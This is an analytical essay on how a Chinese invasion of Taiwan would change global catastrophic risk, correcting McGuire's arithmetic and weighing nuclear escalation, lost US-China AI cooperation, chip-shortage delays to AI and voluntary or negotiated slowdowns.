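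The 5% is a personal judgement. Nuclear powers have fought limited wars without using nuclear weapons, and both sides would have reasons to keep the fighting away from their own territory. But an American strike on China's anti-ship missiles might also destroy nuclear ones, and China might take this for the start of a nuclear attack. McGuire cites one estimate of 6.7% for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis and another of about 1% for a conflict between India and Pakistan. Using these instead of 5% would give totals of 1.2% and 0.2%.

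The 5% estimate is also for a very large war, one that kills 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. McGuire supports it with another forecaster's estimate of the chance of a nuclear exchange that kills at least one person. The two estimates are comparable only if nearly every nuclear war between these countries would be enormous, which McGuire expects.

For AI and biology, McGuire considers only the loss of cooperation between the United States and China. The calculation starts from a 10% chance of an AI or biological catastrophe and assumes that people could prevent 40% of this risk. International coordination would provide 75% of that reduction, and 65% of the coordination would depend on the United States and China. An invasion would then destroy a third of their cooperation:

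10% × 40% × 75% × 65% × 33% = 0.64%

McGuire prefaces these figures with "let's make up some numbers", and only the 10% has a source. The 33% comes from assuming that cooperation would stop for 25 of the 75 years left until 2100. That is probably too low for AI, because the dangerous period could fall entirely within those 25 years. All cooperation on AI would then be lost when it was most needed, and the added AI risk would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.45. The war would add less risk if China and the United States weren't going to cooperate anyway. In a February 2025 interview recounted in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China had shown little interest in American safety proposals.

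The total is also wrong because it adds a nuclear figure (0.9%) that already includes the 37% chance of an invasion to an AI and biology figure (0.64%) that applies only if an invasion happens. On McGuire's inputs, an invasion would add about 3.1 percentage points of risk (2.5 nuclear and 0.64 from AI and biology). Multiplied by the 37% chance of an invasion, that becomes about 1.2 points (0.9 and 0.24).

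### The experts and the superforecasters

McGuire compares the result with two forecasts of total risk from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. Experts on the various dangers put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2100 at 20%. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events in many fields, put it at 9%. At the estimated 1.5 percentage points, a war over Taiwan would account for 8% of the experts' total, or 17% of the superforecasters'. With the corrected 1.2 points, the shares fall to 6% and 13%.

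These baselines differ mostly because the experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe and the superforecasters gave it 2%. McGuire uses the average, 7%, and adds 3% for biology to get the 10% in the calculation. Someone who trusts the experts should therefore expect lost cooperation to do more than twice as much harm as someone who trusts the superforecasters. Neither group was asked to predict how an invasion would change AI risk, so the baselines can't support that part of the estimate.

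### The missing effect on chips

Readers of *Formosa* soon objected that McGuire had left out the war's effect on AI risk, which might be its most important effect. One argued that AI was probably the largest source of catastrophic risk, and that losing Taiwan's chips would change that risk substantially. Another thought this effect would probably outweigh everything else in the estimate, but wasn't sure whether it would raise or lower the risk.

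*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, concludes that a war would almost certainly slow AI. It cites two estimates of the damage to chip-making. One, from a report, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from a more pessimistic discussion, is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

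The delay to AI could be much shorter than either, because developers would keep the chips they already had. The closer they were to building advanced AI, the less a chip shortage would delay it. For example, if developers own 1 million chips, buy another million a year and need 3 million to build advanced AI, they will have enough in two years. If a war cuts their purchases by 70%, it will take almost seven years. But if they need only 1.1 million chips, the same cut lengthens the wait from about five weeks to four months. Better training methods would shorten the delay in both cases.

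A war is also less likely to come first now. When the essay appeared, the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, and some prominent forecasters expected superintelligence only in the 2030s. By November 2026, many expected it sooner. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. If the 37% chance of an invasion within ten years is spread evenly, the chance of one within two years is only about 9%. But the two dates aren't independent, since a government might go to war because it feared its rival's AI.

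### Whether losing the factories would make AI safer

The simplest argument is that a chip shortage would delay advanced AI and give people more time to learn to control it. McGuire mentions a version of this in a footnote. If Taiwan fell without much resistance, China might capture TSMC's factories mostly intact and become the world leader in chip-making. If Taiwan fought back, the longer war might set China's chip industry back a decade, which could give Western developers room to be careful, though McGuire calls such a war a strange thing to hope for.

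The gap between the two countries matters because a developer with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. In the 2025 interview, Amodei wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead over China and use part of it for safety, and warned that if the two were level, nothing would stop either from pressing ahead. By November 2026 he thought American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A war that halved that lead would leave very little time for extra safety tests.

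But a war might not narrow the gap. China also depends on Taiwanese chips, and the United States would probably stop selling it other chips and crack down on smuggling. American developers would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce. China's own factories are less advanced, though they would be hard to stop without bombing them. Even if China occupied Taiwan, TSMC's engineers might not cooperate, and much of the company's advantage is in what they know. The essay tentatively concludes that the United States might keep a good part of its lead.

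A peace deal could narrow the gap more. If China blockaded Taiwan or seized a few small islands, the United States might agree to relax its export controls, or even share chip-making technology, to end the crisis. An American government that didn't expect advanced AI soon might see this as a minor concession. The deal would leave the factories standing and give China better access to chips, so it would cause little delay in AI development and make the race closer.

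Leaders might also realise during the war how important AI was. The essay predicts secret government projects, attacks on chip factories and data centres, and little opportunity for safety research. If both countries destroyed enough of each other's equipment, the war could also delay AI considerably. But the surviving developers would be working under military pressure, so it is hard to determine whether the war would raise or lower the risk from AI.

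One of McGuire's readers suggested that an invasion could make an agreement on AI more likely, for example by frightening both governments. McGuire's comparison with Ukraine supports the opposite view, because Russia's invasion seems to have ended its cooperation with the United States on New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons.

### What an extra year is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) offers a way to compare these effects by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A "step risk" comes with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligent AI. A "state risk", such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to reduce the step risk from AI, but it also adds a year of exposure to state risks without an aligned superintelligence that might protect people from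 them.

McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. State risks add about 0.003 points a year. Engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies add around 8% over the century, or roughly 0.1 points a year if spread evenly. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if researchers make at least a tenth of their expected progress. This conclusion depends on the guess of one point a year, which nobody has measured.

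In a year of war, nuclear conflict is more likely than in an average year, and making AI safe is harder. Given McGuire's inputs, an invasion of Taiwan would carry a 2.5% chance of nuclear war, though most nuclear wars would probably not be existential catastrophes. Safety researchers would also be short of chips, and McAleese expects that holding back a risky technology would be harder in a poorer, more hostile world.

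Suppose advanced AI is five years away and safety research lowers its risk by the same amount each year. If a war delays AI by 20 months, researchers have six years and eight months. They lower the risk more than they would have without the war only if they work at more than 75% of their peacetime pace, since 5 ÷ 6.67 is 0.75. If the delay is 15 years, they only have to exceed 25%. A long shortage could therefore reduce AI risk even if it badly damaged safety research, while a short one could easily increase it. This assumes that developers at war would not ignore the findings.

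### Forced and voluntary delays

Companies can also delay AI on purpose. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for slower progress, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

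Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, presumably because other companies kept going and Anthropic's smaller experiments continued. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

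A chip shortage would affect every developer that relied on Taiwan, and none of them could choose to end it. If it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two months, that would still be at least 20 times as long as the postponement from Anthropic's delay. But Anthropic delayed to work on particular safety problems, whereas nobody would have planned how to use the time from a shortage, and companies might give their remaining chips to whatever earned money or helped the war effort.

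Voluntary delays have their own weaknesses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, adds that rivals can win customers and researchers while a company waits. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

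A pause in training and a shortage of chips would also have different effects once they ended. If developers stop training but factories keep making chips, cheap hardware accumulates, and many more groups may be able to build advanced AI afterwards. McAleese calls this a "hardware overhang" and considers it dangerous because small groups may have no safety staff and are harder to inspect. A chip shortage wouldn't cause this problem, but researchers could spend years improving their methods while they waited for hardware, so that AI advanced very quickly once the factories reopened.

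A negotiated pause could be as long as a forced delay and as purposeful as a voluntary one. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China stop frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither is cheating. The article compares the plan to a fairy tale because the plan needs so much political goodwill. A war over Taiwan would probably make the plan impossible for years, and any estimate of how much a chip shortage would improve safety should account for that loss.

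### More informative forecasts

The essay on Taiwan war timelines calls for forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive if there were a war. To estimate the effect on risk, forecasters would also need to give the chance of an AI catastrophe with and without an invasion by 2030. They should consider an invasion with a cause unrelated to AI, such as a Taiwanese declaration of independence, so that the comparison doesn't include the effects of an already reckless AI race.

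A single average could also hide large effects. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 7% without a war, 5% if a war destroys Taiwan's factories and 12% if a war ends in a settlement that gives China access to them. If the first outcome of a war has a 70% chance and the second 30%, the average risk after a war is 7.1%. Reporting only this average would make it seem that a war hardly matters. Separate forecasts for blockades are just as important, since Manifold's invasion questions probably don't count blockades.

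Forecasters could be tested on short-term questions, such as how much compute American and Chinese developers would have two years after an invasion began, how many months would separate their best models, and what share of compute the leading companies would spend on safety. Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 in time for the results to be useful.

As McGuire recognises, people tend to give an event a higher probability when detailed questions make them consider each way it could happen separately. Forecasters should therefore estimate the overall risk first, then check whether their estimates for the separate scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is, add up to the same number.
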